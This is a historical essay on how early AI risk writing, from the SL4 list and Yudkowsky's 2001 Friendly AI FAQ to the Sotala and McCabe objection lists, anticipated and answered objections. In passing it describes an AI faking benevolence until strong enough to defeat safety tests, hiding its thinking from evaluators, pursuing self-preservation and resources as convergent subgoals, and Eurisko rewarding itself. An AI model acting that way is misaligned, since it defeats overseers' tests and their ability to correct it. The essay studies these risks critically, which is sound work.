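# How early AI risk arguments were shaped by anticipated objections and lists of rebuttals

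## The early community and the practice of answering objections in advance

From about 2000, a small circle of programmers, futurists and philosophers argued that people might one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could destroy humanity. Much of their writing took the form of objection lists, which state expected objections one by one and answer each. An FAQ is also an objection list when its questions are really objections, such as "Can't we just program the superintelligence not to harm us?" The genre runs from a 2001 FAQ on safe AI to material for the general public in the 2020s. Its history raises the question of whether these lists changed which worries people took seriously or only recorded what readers were already asking.

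### A small community

The circle grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In the 1990s transhumanists talked on the Extropians mailing list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names members including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then in his teens.

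In 1999 Yudkowsky started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who hoped to bring about the singularity, by which they meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. His announcement, *LIST* (Yudkowsky 1999), recorded complaints that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now. The first priority in *LIST* was to attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers", who had resources that the enthusiasts lacked.

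The SL4 mailing list, where much of the early argument took place, started in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the ideas furthest from what most people could calmly discuss. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant recalls that members argued over whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and he persuaded the participant, though not everyone. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky himself only realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. So at least one objection he later answered was close to a view he had once held.

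Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It originally aimed to build a self-improving "Friendly AI", its term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Its emphasis later moved from building to prevention. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe.

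The Institute was tiny. Emerson (2004), in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, thanked nine donors for March and April combined. The team that was to build the AI had two confirmed members, and the Institute was looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The same bulletin shows that the Institute was already preparing answers to objections in advance. The film *I, Robot* was due that July, and Emerson asked volunteers to help with a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", which was aimed at cinema-goers rather than AI researchers and would explain why Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics would not make real machines moral.

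The audience grew after 2006, when the Institute held its first Singularity Summit and Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky also wrote. About 600 people came to the second Summit, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for *Reason* magazine (Bailey, 2007). In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community site seeded with his posts from Overcoming Bias.

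LessWrong's surveys give a rough picture of the readers who chose to answer them. The 2009 survey, *Survey Results*, had 166 respondents, of whom 160 were men; the median age was 25. *2011 Survey Results* (2011) had 1,090 respondents, including 366 computer scientists but only 43 people involved in AI. Only 16.5 per cent picked "unfriendly AI" as the existential risk they feared most (an existential risk is one of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects), slightly fewer than picked an engineered pandemic. An author answering objections on LessWrong was therefore writing partly for doubters within the community. These doubters were young and technical, but few of them did AI research for a living.

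*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces a more standard vocabulary to the online communities and research centres of this period. Insider language has persisted. In a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues counted shared jargon and close-knit networks among the sources of the community's influence, but also saw a risk of intellectual monoculture.

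### The argument in four steps

The case that the lists defended has four steps:

1. Machines can come to surpass human beings in general intelligence.
2. They may do so fast.
3. Their goals need not be our goals.
4. A very capable system with other goals is dangerous.

All four appear in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, last updated in 2013. To support the claim that machines can surpass us, MIRI cited successes in single domains, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 and its quiz-playing system Watson in 2011. These are weak evidence about general intelligence, and MIRI conceded that computers remained "far short" of it. A better argument in the FAQ is that engineers might copy a human brain in software and run it faster without ever discovering the principles of intelligence.

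The claim about speed goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI's quotation stops just before that proviso, which is odd because the proviso states the central problem of Friendly AI.

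Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose that each improvement makes possible a further improvement *r* times as large. The total gain is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which settles at 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below one and grows without limit otherwise. If *r* is one half, the total is only twice the first gain. Good's reasoning shows that there would be a further round, but not that *r* is at least one or how long each round would take. Alan Turing had made a similar point in 1950 by comparing minds to an atomic pile, in which a disturbance dies away unless the pile is above a critical size. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", giving back less than one idea for each idea they receive, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Later writers call the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI "takeoff", which is hard if it is very fast and soft if it is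 gradual.

MIRI described human minds as "a tiny dot" in the space of possible minds and saw no reason why a machine should share human motives. Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The thesis is meant to counter the hope that a clever enough machine would work out for itself how to be good. By itself, it implies only that a machine could be highly intelligent and have bad goals, not that anyone is likely to build one.

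The argument that an AI with different goals would be dangerous came mainly from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who spoke at the 2007 Summit. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so an AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its designers had asked for. In Bostrom's example, a machine tasked with making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who interferes. MIRI added that a weak AI with bad goals might do best by faking benevolence until it was strong, which would undermine safety tests. These arguments all assume that the machine maximises some fixed quantity. Burden and colleagues question that assumption because humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose their behaviour that way.

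An opponent of an argument with several steps has to refute only one of them. Different opponents will choose different steps, so a defender ends up with a list of separate replies.

### From Turing's nine objections to the FAQ

The practice of answering objections in advance is much older than the Singularity Institute. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. He then answered nine objections to the idea that machines can think: the theological objection (thinking belongs to the immortal soul), the "heads in the sand" objection (the consequences would be too dreadful), the mathematical objection (Gödel's theorem sets limits on machines), the argument from consciousness, arguments from various disabilities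 (no machine will ever do X), Lady Lovelace's objection (a machine does only what we know how to order it to do), and the arguments from continuity in the nervous system, from the informality of human behaviour and from extrasensory perception.

Several of the objections Alan Turing answered in 1950 return in the AI risk lists. MIRI replied to Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem, and Hubert Dreyfus, who held that human skill does not reduce to formal rules. Their arguments are modern versions of what Turing called the mathematical objection and the argument from informality. MIRI also replied to John Searle and Ned Block, who doubted that certain kinds of machine could have minds. That reply is good, because an intelligence explosion needs machines that solve problems better than people do, whether or not they are conscious. MIRI's reply to Penrose and Dreyfus, that an explosion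 does not require a "classical computational system", is true but weak, because AI researchers were programming digital computers.

Two other objections that Turing answered in 1950 reappear in the risk lists as reasons for concern. The first was dread, which had led people to deny that machines could think, and which Turing thought called for consolation more than refutation. The risk lists argue that the dread is justified, and the objectors they answer are the ones offering comfort. Turing himself moved toward this view. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his 1951 warning that machines might come to think more intelligently than we do, and that we would feel "greatly humbled" even if we could still turn off the power. The second was Lovelace's point that a machine follows its program to the letter, which was once a reason to think little of machines. MIRI considers this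 "literalness" a main source of danger, because nobody knows how to write down exactly what people want. MIRI's FAQ does not include the theological and telepathic objections.

The practical model was the Usenet FAQ, which was humbler than Turing's paper. Usenet was a network of discussion groups that predated the web. Its regulars grew tired of newcomers asking the same questions, so they compiled the answers and reposted them every few weeks. Programmers of the 1990s knew the convention well. The format implies that people have often asked these questions, and that a polite newcomer reads the answers before reopening the subject. An author who uses it for objections that nobody has yet made benefits from those assumptions without justification.

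### How a list could shape a debate

Whoever writes a list of objections chooses which ones to include. The last objection on Turing's list shows how much this choice depends on the writer and the time. It was based on telepathy, for which he called the statistical evidence "overwhelming". He considered the argument "quite a strong one" and proposed a telepathy-proof room to address it. Omissions matter at least as much, since a reader who sees twenty objections answered may assume there are no others.

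An author also groups objections under headings, and the grouping determines what kind of reply counts as adequate. Turing suggested that the arguments from disabilities were often disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. When that is true, one reply answers both, but the same reply doesn't address someone who literally means that a machine will never learn from experience.

Finally, a list can shift the burden of proof to the next objector. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and that he would otherwise not have taken such pains over the fallacies in contrary views. Refuting nine objections to a claim does not establish it. MIRI did something similar with proposals for constraining a superintelligence. It argued that if one way round a constraint is blocked, the machine will find another, so anyone who believes in constraints must always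 offer one more proposal. Burden and colleagues explain that such problems look intractable because superintelligence is defined as able to outwit humanity at every turn.

Suppose the replies leave a reader 80 per cent confident in each of the four steps, given the ones before. Every objection then seems to have a decent answer, but the reader should be only about 41 per cent confident in the whole argument (0.8 to the fourth power). That may still be alarming, but it leaves more room for doubt than a reader with no objections left would feel.

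None of this makes lists of rebuttals dishonest. Anyone can criticize a written reply, and having one saves people from repeating the same conversation. Research on persuasion has some bearing on whether the lists had any of these effects.

### Seven classes of objection

Comparing lists written twenty years apart requires common headings. The seven below are this reference's own and do not appear in the lists.

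- Feasibility and timing: machines cannot surpass people, or not for a very long time. MIRI reported that 41 per cent of participants at AI@50, a 2006 conference, expected machine intelligence never to reach the human level.
- The machine's motive or means to do harm: it would not want to hurt anyone, or could not. "Intelligence is no match for a gun" is an objection about means, and MIRI replied that intelligence produced the gun.
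- Whether safety is easy or impossible: a simple precaution will do, or no precaution could. The usual example is keeping the machine in a "box", with no access to the internet.
- Speed of change: progress will be too gradual for a sudden loss of control. At the 2007 Summit, Bailey reports, Google's Peter Norvig pointed out that world output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that his own claim was mainly about information technology.
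- Politics and regulation: governments should handle the problem, or their attempts would fail or do harm. James Hughes, a transhumanist, suggested at the same meeting that perhaps only governments should own such machines; Bailey objected that governments are dangerous owners and that others would build in secret.
- Present harms and priorities: other problems deserve the attention first. This class includes the distraction objection, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI does now. MIRI granted that battlefield robots might be "the most immediate concern", then set them aside as outside the scope of Friendly AI.
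- The people making the argument: they are cranks, or have something to gain. The astronomer Martin Rees, as Burden and colleagues recount, placed Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

Some objections fit two classes. The proposal to confine an AI to a box is an argument that safety is easy, but it also belongs with objections about the machine's means to do harm, since the box would take those away. Norvig's figures count equally against a fast takeoff and against an early arrival of advanced AI.

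The classes also differ in whether they dispute the four-step argument. People who doubt feasibility, speed, motive or means reject one of its steps, and those who hope for an easy safeguard reject the claim that the danger would remain despite ordinary precautions. A person can accept all four steps and still object on grounds of politics, present harms or the people involved. An author who lists objections by checking where a reader might disagree with the argument will easily find the objections to its steps, but has no particular reason to think of the others.

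## The 2001 Friendly AI FAQ

The 2001 FAQ is an appendix to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which takes about 280 pages to explain how programmers might build an AI that stays good for humanity while it rewrites its own code. The FAQ fills some fifteen pages near the end. Transhumanists had been commenting on a draft since April, and the Singularity Institute released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001.

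He offered the FAQ to people without time for the whole work, and to people with "an objection so strong" that they would not read on without some assurance. He wrote in the preface that a short answer would "at least tell you that someone has thought about it". Some answers do no more than that, such as those on whether AIs would be selfish and whether they would hold self-serving beliefs, which give only section numbers to look up.

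Yudkowsky wrote that the questions came from years of discussion on mailing lists. If so, "FAQ" is a more accurate name for this document than for most objection lists, because people had actually asked these questions. But those people were all on the mailing lists, and Yudkowsky chose which of their questions to include.

### Defining Friendliness, and whether to try

The FAQ contains twenty-one objections and three questions about the document itself. Three of the objections concern the definition of Friendliness: that morality is relative, that the programmers' unconscious preconceptions would distort the definition, and that nobody had given Yudkowsky the right to decide.

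Yudkowsky replied to the relativist that if 95 per cent of people think it would be bad for an AI to wipe out humanity, programmers have at least one definite target. That is a good answer to someone who thinks "Friendly" means nothing, though it doesn't help with questions on which people disagree. His answer about preconceptions is weaker. He wrote that the AI will grow up, test what its programmers told it and correct their mistakes. Evidence will eventually contradict a false belief about medicine, but it can't show that a value is mistaken unless the AI already has a standard for judging values. In the body of the work, he proposed that the AI treat its programmers' statements about Friendliness as evidence about a target outside itself, but somebody still has to specify that target.

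Yudkowsky answers the question "Who are you to decide?" with "Absolutely nobody!" He explains that he wants to build a mind like Martin Luther King's, which would take no orders from its programmers. This may not reassure people who worry about unaccountable power. They would be even less reassured by his prediction, which appears in the chapters but not in the FAQ, that the first superintelligence will become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system.

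Five more questions, under the heading "Is Friendly AI really a good idea?", ask whether the project is wise. The FAQ's answer to the heading is "Yes." On what happens if something goes wrong despite every safeguard, Yudkowsky said that nothing is perfectly safe and that trying hard to build Friendly AI is safer than any alternative. He argued for that comparison in a different chapter. The last question is whether an uploaded human, a person whose mind runs on a computer, should become the first superintelligence instead. He preferred an AI that had passed "wisdom tournaments", simulated trials in which it must make the right moral decisions despite false information, deliberate bugs and having half its brain shut down. These trials can't settle the matter if the AI can hide what it is thinking, and his own list of cautious design assumptions includes the assumption that an AI would probably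 succeed in hiding it.

### The reply to anthropomorphism

The remaining thirteen questions are under a heading written as a template, "Won't AIs necessarily be [insert some quality just like the human version]?" Six are about whether AIs must come from evolution, or must be human-like, selfish, prone to self-serving beliefs, subject to pain and pleasure, or bent on goals of their own. Three are about whether a community of AIs would be more efficient, inventive or trustworthy than a single AI. Another three are about whether an AI's goals would remain stable, and the full text of the last question is "But . . ."

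Yudkowsky answered most of these with one rule, that a human trait such as resentment will not appear in a program unless someone puts it there. Such a trait is a "complex functional adaptation", a mechanism with many interacting parts that natural selection built over millions of years.

His worked example is what happens when somebody punches an AI on the nose. A human hits back by reflex. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To invent retaliation from scratch, it would have to work out several things:

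- The blow was deliberate.
- The attacker was aiming at "the AI" as a whole and not at, say, its memory chips.
- Two parties can be opponents, as they are in chess.
- Hitting back discourages further blows, because humans anticipate retaliation.

Even then, the AI would use retaliation as a tactic when it helped, without holding a grudge. It would also have little reason to make retaliation a reflex. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so people need responses prepared in advance, whereas a processor running two billion steps a second can check each time whether retaliating serves its goals.

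He treated selfishness in the same way. Human goals revolve around "I" because natural selection worked mainly on individuals. An altruistic person has to overcome this tendency, which an AI would lack. He called this difference the "foundation stone" of Friendly AI.

The argument works against the film robot that resents its servitude and declares mankind obsolete. It is weaker as a case that machines will lack human traits, because a machine can also acquire them by copying people. In a footnote, Yudkowsky granted that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from human literature, and that it might just as easily try to strangle its attacker or burst into tears. The leading AI systems of the 2020s learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so his exception has become the normal case. These systems may have nothing like human resentment, but the absence of evolved instincts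 from their code is no longer enough to show that.

The answers about communities of AIs rest on the idea that humans, unlike computers, come in one size and have to combine to do anything big. Yudkowsky compared humans to Lego and AI to clay, and concluded that two AIs cannot do anything that one cannot. This is reasonable for computing power but doubtful for trust, because two AIs from independent teams could catch each other's errors, while a single AI with a subtly wrong goal has nobody to point out the mistake. Yudkowsky himself thought it prudent to assume that the programmers would make "fundamental philosophical errors".

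### Can a means become an end?

Yudkowsky said the question he heard most often was what happens if an AI's "subgoals" overthrow its "supergoals". A supergoal is something the AI wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only as a means. In his design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and all other goals, including curiosity and self-improvement, serve it. The worry is that an AI that explores in order to help people might come to value exploring for its own sake and stop caring about people.

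His reply has nine points, and the core of it can go into a formula. Let U(o) measure how well an outcome *o* meets the supergoal. The AI gives each possible action *a* the value

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o),

which adds up the worth of every outcome, weighted by its probability if the AI takes that action. It then picks the action with the highest value. Subgoals do not appear in the formula at all. Yudkowsky made the same point in words: one can always redescribe such a system as a set of predictions plus its supergoals.

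Suppose an hour of exploring has a 30 per cent chance of producing 10 units of help to people, and uses resources worth 1 unit. Its value is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the AI explores. If exploring would also cut off a hospital's electricity, doing 50 units of harm, the value falls to −48 and the AI stops, because curiosity has no value of its own that could offset the harm.

The reply is correct for a machine that works this way. But the AI also has to foresee the consequences that matter, its programmers have to give it the right U, and it has to keep choosing by V.

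Yudkowsky described a failure of foresight in which an AI, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware without considering the inhabitants. He answered that any AI able to do this would be clever enough to notice the problem, and that smaller mistakes of the same kind would show up in the laboratory first. This answer is reasonable as long as the AI's supergoal is right. He wrote that making the proof itself the supergoal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he added that turning a means into a supergoal was one of the more common proposals among people who wanted to control AIs.

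The objectors were really asking whether the machine would keep choosing by V. Yudkowsky replied that a subgoal with independent force would be a bug, and that self-improving AIs "don't like bugs in their code". But an AI decides what counts as a bug by its current goals. If it already values curiosity partly for its own sake, it may conclude that the old supergoal needs fixing. Something similar had already happened on a small scale in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that learned its own rules of thumb. Part of the program found a way to mark itself as desirable. Yudkowsky mentions Eurisko in his glossary, but it would have been worth mentioning in this answer too.

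The answer therefore holds for the machine he had designed on paper, which was not a neural network. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and their engineers shape them by rewarding behaviour rather than by writing U into them.

The objection also reappeared after Yudkowsky had answered it. In *Robot Ethics*, an academic abstract from 2007 or later, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather argued that a self-modifying AI with an alien nature would drop its artificial sympathy for humanity before anything else. Yudkowsky had denied that an AI has any nature beneath its goals that could conflict with Friendliness. Blake and colleagues cited his work but did not address that denial. They wanted engineers to build AIs with natures like ours and to treat them as equals. Yudkowsky had already considered a similar idea. He thought friendship based on mutual benefit would come naturally to an AI only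 while humans were roughly its equals. After that, it would need as much deliberate design as unconditional Friendliness.

Yudkowsky was plainly running out of patience by the entry "But . . .", which he answers with a script of what he called the "Standard" discussion. An unnamed "Somebody" asks what happens if the AI decides to do "[something only a human would want]", and Yudkowsky replies that such instincts do not appear in source code. Somebody insists that everyone needs to do this thing. Yudkowsky grants that it might be useful as a means. Somebody then predicts that the AI will make it an instinct for efficiency, and Yudkowsky replies that a Friendly AI would not accept horrifying consequences for a tiny gain in speed. He never specifies the thing, writing only placeholders such as "[whatever]".

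A script like this saves time if every objector makes the same mistake, but its first blank is worded as if they all do. An objector might have in mind something that is not peculiar to humans, such as staying in existence. In the body of the work, Yudkowsky anticipated Omohundro's argument by about six years. His list of "convergent" subgoals, useful for almost any supergoal, includes surviving, becoming more effective and converting human bodies into computing material. He judged them "not a killer problem", since a really Friendly AI would pursue them only where they served Friendliness. But he also gave them as the main reason to ensure that the first superintelligence was Friendly.

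The FAQ includes almost none of this, so anyone who read no further would miss the best reason for alarm in the whole work. Its answer to whether AIs will serve their own goals instead of humanity's begins, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?"

### The imagined opponent

Most objectors in this FAQ are more frightened of AI than Yudkowsky was. They expect it to turn selfish, rebel or drift away from its purpose, so most answers argue that people can build a safe AI. Yudkowsky did not dismiss all fear of AI, but he complained that Hollywood "has trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". In his view, people imagine a resentful genie that twists a wish on purpose, when they should think of a golem that does not understand what its maker meant.

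The questions also show how unusual the audience was. One is whether capitalism is necessary for efficiency, and in the body of the document Yudkowsky argued at length with people who thought a society of selfish, competing AIs would outperform a society of Friendly ones.

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that evolution gave humans both their malice and their kindness, and that neither would appear in a machine by itself. He used this principle to calm people who expected AI to be malicious. Later lists rely on much the same principle, but mostly to warn people who are counting on AI to be kind. MIRI's 2013 FAQ, for example, answers people who suppose that programming a superintelligence not to harm anyone would be simple.

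The 2001 FAQ does not include the objection that a superintelligence would discover for itself how to be good. Yudkowsky had held this view not long before and, by his own later account, had not entirely given it up. He still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that the view was wrong. Perhaps the FAQ omits the objection because he still partly agreed with it.

The FAQ omits four of the seven classes of objection: feasibility and timing, speed of change, politics and regulation, and present harms. People on transhumanist mailing lists probably needed little persuading that superintelligent machines would come, perhaps soon. The omission of politics is harder to explain, because Yudkowsky had a lot to say about the subject.

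### Bans, rules and "selective support"

In a chapter on policy, Yudkowsky marked relinquishment and regulation with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

Relinquishment means ensuring that nobody ever develops a technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed it in *Wired* in 2000, writing that "we" must give up certain lines of research. Yudkowsky replied that there is no such "we". He argued that if humanity were united enough to abstain from AI, it could more easily end world hunger. He expected that, at most, the United States and most other countries would adopt a ban. Computers would keep improving, putting AI within reach of defiant states, then smaller factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". Anyone who thought the world could give up computing progress, he wrote, should first try getting it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian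 uses. A failed ban would also do damage by driving AI projects out of public view and giving the lead to people less likely to care about Friendliness.

This is a strong argument that a permanent ban would fail, but a weaker argument against delay. Yudkowsky argued that faster computers make AI easier to build but do nothing to make it Friendly, so waiting only makes matters worse. That is true if the theory of Friendliness makes no progress in the meantime. He assumed that a ban would also cripple work on the theory, but that would depend on how governments drafted the ban.

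He had several reasons for rejecting regulation:

- The most advanced projects will have the brightest researchers, who are the most likely to get Friendliness right.
- A committee would impose whatever sounded most plausible to it, probably "unbreakable" rules in the style of Asimov.
- Official backing for any one theory would slow the search for a better one.
- No court could check compliance. A law that requires well-structured code gets code that looks well structured.

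The point about courts is the best of these, since regulators can enforce only what they can observe, and in 2001 nobody knew what a safe AI would look like from outside. Trust in the brightest researchers is the weakest, because people who are good at building AI may lack the skill or interest to make it safe. Yudkowsky also undermined this point earlier in the same chapter by arguing that building AI takes less brilliance as computing power grows, until "any good hacker" may be able to do it. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred, which seems like a reason to limit the number. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the neglect of politics a fundamental error.

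"Selective support" means choosing the technology one prefers and speeding it up. This has a practical advantage over legislation because a research project can start with a handful of supporters rather than the majority needed to pass a law. The Singularity Institute was already doing this, and Yudkowsky recommended supporting the Institute as one way to follow the policy.

No question in the FAQ mentions governments, laws or bans. The closest is about things going wrong despite every safeguard, and its answer refers readers to the policy chapter in general and to its comparisons between technologies, but not to the pages on regulation. Yet Yudkowsky wrote that he had heard "a lot of proposals" for making some feature of AI design mandatory, and he wondered why relinquishment kept coming up. He may have seen the people who raised these ideas as supporters of bad policies rather than as objectors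 to Friendly AI. But the FAQ was meant to show doubtful readers that somebody had considered their objections, and it would have left readers with political objections thinking otherwise.

### What Yudkowsky later withdrew

Yudkowsky replaced the definition of Friendliness within three years. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those wishes agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then Fred wants box B in the sense that matters. This answers the question "Who are you to decide?" more fully than the example of Martin Luther King did.

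Yudkowsky's estimate of the difficulty changed more. In 2001 he expected Friendliness to take no more than a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI, and he hoped to win "cleanly, safely". In 2004 he wrote that "the hard part" was designing a goal system that does not automatically wipe out the human species. For example, an AI that learns to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This failure requires only a programmer with a plausible training method, not the spectacularly stupid programmer needed to produce the AI obsessed with the Riemann hypothesis. He also warned that arguing about what Friendliness should mean, the subject of the 2001 FAQ's opening questions, was "easy, fun, and distracting".

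In later autobiographical posts he was harsher about himself. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after taking up Friendly AI he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure", any more than a teenager without a seat belt believes in car accidents. He blamed his younger self for wanting to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money, when he should have admitted that he did not know how. On his homepage he asked visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In the forum thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, an admirer accused him of "brand control" for condemning, deleting or withholding so much of his early work, and praised the 2001 text for its specific proposals, which much of the machine ethics literature lacked.

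At first he still thought his political warnings about the effects of regulation were more or less right, but he had come to see his hopes for science and private industry as equally misguided. This undercut his 2001 argument, which had relied mainly on leading researchers doing better than a committee. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, a policy close to the relinquishment he had once dismissed as impossible.

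## The objection lists of 2007 and 2008

In October 2007 Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI, published *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*. In January 2008 Thomas McCabe posted a series called "Singularity Objections" to the SL4 mailing list. Both used the simplest form of objection list, stating each objection in a sentence and then answering it in anything from a single line to several paragraphs.

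Most of Sotala's imagined objectors were less frightened of AI than he was, whereas most of those in Yudkowsky's 2001 FAQ were more frightened than Yudkowsky. Only four of the fourteen objections (3, 4, 11 and 12) would come from people who doubt that people can make a superintelligence safe. The other ten would come from people who think superintelligence is impossible, harmless, easy to manage or too far off to worry about.

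Sotala later revised his page, so not everything on it dates from 2007. Its further reading list includes three papers that he called "more recent (and better)" in a note on another old essay, *Why care about artificial intelligence?* The answer about extrapolating graphs dates from January 2008 or earlier, because McCabe's post contains most of it word for word.

### Fourteen objections in four classes

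| Class | Sotala's objections |
|---|---|
| Feasibility and timing | 1. Growth has limits. 2. Extrapolating graphs proves nothing. 6. No single scale can measure intelligence. 7. No AI will ever match a human exactly. 9. It is too early to start thinking about Friendly AI. |
| Motive or means to do harm | 4. Why would a superintelligence care about us? 5. The idea of a hostile AI is anthropomorphic. 8. Intelligence isn't everything. 14. Nobody will put machines in positions of power. |
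| Safety easy or impossible | 3. A superintelligence could remove human tampering from its own code. 11. "Friendliness" is too vague. 12. The AI might misinterpret its goals. 13. People could build AIs as pure advisors. |
| Speed of change | 10. Development will be gradual, and methods for dealing with it will turn up. |
| Politics and regulation | None |
| Present harms and priorities | None |
| The people making the argument | None |

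Two of these placements are debatable. "Too early" can mean that other problems deserve the money first, but Sotala took it as a point about timing. Objection 14 is partly political because it predicts what governments and companies will choose to do. Sotala treated it as a point about reliability, arguing that people stay in charge because machines mishandle unusual cases, and that they will be less reluctant to give up control as the machines improve. A reader commented that Copenhagen's metro already ran without drivers.

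On human-like motives, Sotala used Yudkowsky's principle from 2001 to answer two opposing objections. To people who expect an AI to strip out its programmers' influence, he replied that "capability does not imply motive". He wrote that he could drive a knife through his own heart but doesn't, and that parents did not choose to love their children but have no wish to stop. This reply is reassuring only about an AI that already has the right motives. To people who think that fear of a hostile AI is anthropomorphic, he granted that hostility is unlikely but argued that indifference is dangerous enough. People who burn down a forest to build luxury housing have nothing against the animals in it. That short answer states the main reason for alarm, which Yudkowsky had mostly kept out of his FAQ.

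The reply to "intelligence isn't everything" is more mixed. Sotala pointed out that early humans had no sharp teeth or poison spikes and came to dominate anyway. But that took many humans a very long time, and the objector is picturing one machine. Sotala then argued that if people can think of several ways for an AI to gain power, a superintelligence must have many more that nobody can imagine, a claim that no evidence could count against.

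He agreed with two of the objections. He wrote that "Friendliness" is too vague, and that this is a reason to spend more on the problem. He called how to stop an AI misreading its goals "an open implementation problem". These replies are honest, but the title would lead a reader to expect more.

Although Sotala included no political objections, some of his answers depend on politics. He favoured Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more. Sotala described an AI that weights each possible future by how strongly people want it. Under this controversial voting rule, a small group with an intense desire may overrule a larger group that mildly prefers the opposite. He expected everyone to welcome the scheme anyway, because a perfect version would produce the same world whoever built it, but people who distrust the builders are unlikely to assume that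 the version they build would be perfect.

### Shared text and one-line rebuttals

McCabe's post on technological progress in *Singularity Objections* (2008), sent to the list on 29 January, has eight entries. Seven concern feasibility and timing. The eighth, the charge that the singularity is a religious Rapture in disguise, belongs with objections to the people making the argument.

The longest answer appears in both McCabe's post and Sotala's page. Both versions argue that more processing power and better brain scanning will probably produce AI in the near future, and both mention a one-second simulation as complex as half a mouse brain. McCabe's version has an extra paragraph on working memory. Sotala may well have written that too, because its reference marks page numbers with "s.", the Finnish and Swedish abbreviation. The post contains stray "[edit]" labels, which suggest that McCabe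 pasted the text from a wiki, and one sentence breaks off after "there's a very".

Because of the copying, an objection that appears in both lists was not necessarily raised more often than one that appears in a single list. The second appearance shows only that McCabe had access to the same text.

The shared answer was right about processing power but has so far been wrong about the route to AI. Today's leading systems did not come from brain scans or from molecular nanotechnology, which both versions also expected to help. The answer also argued, more accurately, that engineers with enough computing power might produce minds without understanding them, as evolution did. Engineers did this by training neural networks rather than by simulating evolution, and they did not first need a theory of how minds work.

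Six of McCabe's entries consist of an objection and a "rebuttal synopsis" of a few lines. The term implies a longer rebuttal, but the post doesn't include one for any of the six. The label let him record that an objection had failed before anyone had written out why.

Some of the synopses would have been hard to expand. To the objection that AI is something out of a film, McCabe replied that moon rockets were also fiction until 1969, but other fictional technologies, such as time machines, have never been built. To the suspicion that people always predict great changes within their own lifetimes, he replied that the singularity would be a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands of years. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether wishful thinking had distorted the predicted dates. To the objection that simpler AI, such as self-driving cars, had made notoriously slow progress, he replied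 that companies use a lot of successful AI under other names. He then admitted that only an industry-wide survey could show how much progress there had been, and that he knew of none. That is a fair answer in a forum post, but calling it a "rebuttal" gives the impression that the objection has been dealt with.

### "Too early to start"

Sotala granted that this objection had "some merit", but replied that AI researchers needed a habit of caution, which takes either decades or a catastrophe to develop. The engineers who designed the Chernobyl reactor had not acquired it. He also quoted Yudkowsky's warning that techniques such as neural networks are opaque, and that the field might end up with powerful, mature methods that nobody could make safe without redoing thirty years of work.

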